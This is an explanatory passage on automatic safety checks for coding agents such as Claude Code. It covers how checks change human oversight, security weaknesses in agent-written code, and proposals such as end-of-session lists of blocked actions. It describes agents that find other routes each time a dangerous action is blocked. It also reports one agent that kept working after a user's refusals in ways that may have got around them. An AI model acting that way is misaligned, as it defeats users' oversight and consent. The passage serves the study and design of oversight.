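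Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous commands. If a developer reviewed each action by hand and caught dangerous commands at the testers' average rate, she would let 86 through. The automatic check, at its rate in the same experiment, would let 11 through. She can therefore rely on the absence of an interruption much more than before, at least for dangerous commands.

When a check blocks an agent's dangerous actions, the user learns less about the agent. If the agent tries something dangerous twice in every session and finds another way each time it is blocked, its sessions may look the same to her as those of an agent that never tries. She may then switch the check off because it has never seemed to do anything.

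The absence of an interruption also doesn't mean the work is correct. The check screens for harmful actions, and edits inside the project bypass it. A developer who used to read changes as she approved them now has to read them afterwards, if she reads them at all. The pushback that Baumann and colleagues recorded after 39% of turns was mostly about incorrect work, such as a misunderstood request or a feature that was still broken, and auto mode doesn't prevent such problems.

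Some errors don't show up even when the developer tries out the program. In the April data, commits (sets of saved changes) in which the agent had written at least 99% of the code introduced 0.76 apparent security weaknesses per 1,000 lines. The rate was 0.14 where people and agents had both written code, and 0.08 where people had written all of it. Yet users kept more of the agent's code when it had written nearly everything (59%) than when people had written some of it (38%), despite the higher rate of weaknesses. They may have kept more because the code suited their purpose better, or because they looked at it less closely. These figures don't show that a lack of supervision caused the weaknesses, because an automated scanner identified them and the projects probably differed in other ways.

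The remaining stops could become more useful. A developer who sees three questions in an afternoon instead of eighty prompts has more time for each, and only she can say which of two designs she prefers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code already stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval or confirmation made up 11%. The agent can also have a lower threshold for asking if she answers carefully.

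The return to manual approval after repeated blocks may work less well. It happens in the sessions where the agent has tried the most doubtful things, so these prompts deserve more attention than the ones that auto mode replaced. But the user hasn't been following the work and may be in the habit of clicking "approve". An experiment like the one with the testers could place the dangerous command just after manual approval resumes, and compare people who had seen no prompts until then with people who had seen fifty.

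A short list at the end of each session, showing what the check blocked and what the agent did instead, could give users back some of the lost information. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, but 42% sometimes skimped on reading its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much text. A list of two or three blocked actions would be easier to read than a full log.

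Such a list would also help with a problem one of their interviewees described. After he refused several of an agent's requests, it stopped asking but carried on with the work, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusals or got around them. In auto mode, the agent is supposed to carry on after a block, so many more users will be in his position, often without knowing that there was a block. Researchers could show the list to half of a group of users and see whether that half checked more of the work than the other half in sessions where the agent had tried something doubtful, and no more in other sessions.

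The October extension to other apps raises these questions for people who don't write software. Anthropic cautions that the move from approving to watching may be slower, or take another form, where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, and can usually restore an earlier version if it doesn't. A bookkeeper can't run a test on 600 thank-you letters or recall them once they are sent. An automatic check might stop an agent from posting the donor list on a public website, but it would have no basis for blocking a letter that thanks the wrong Maria Jensen.
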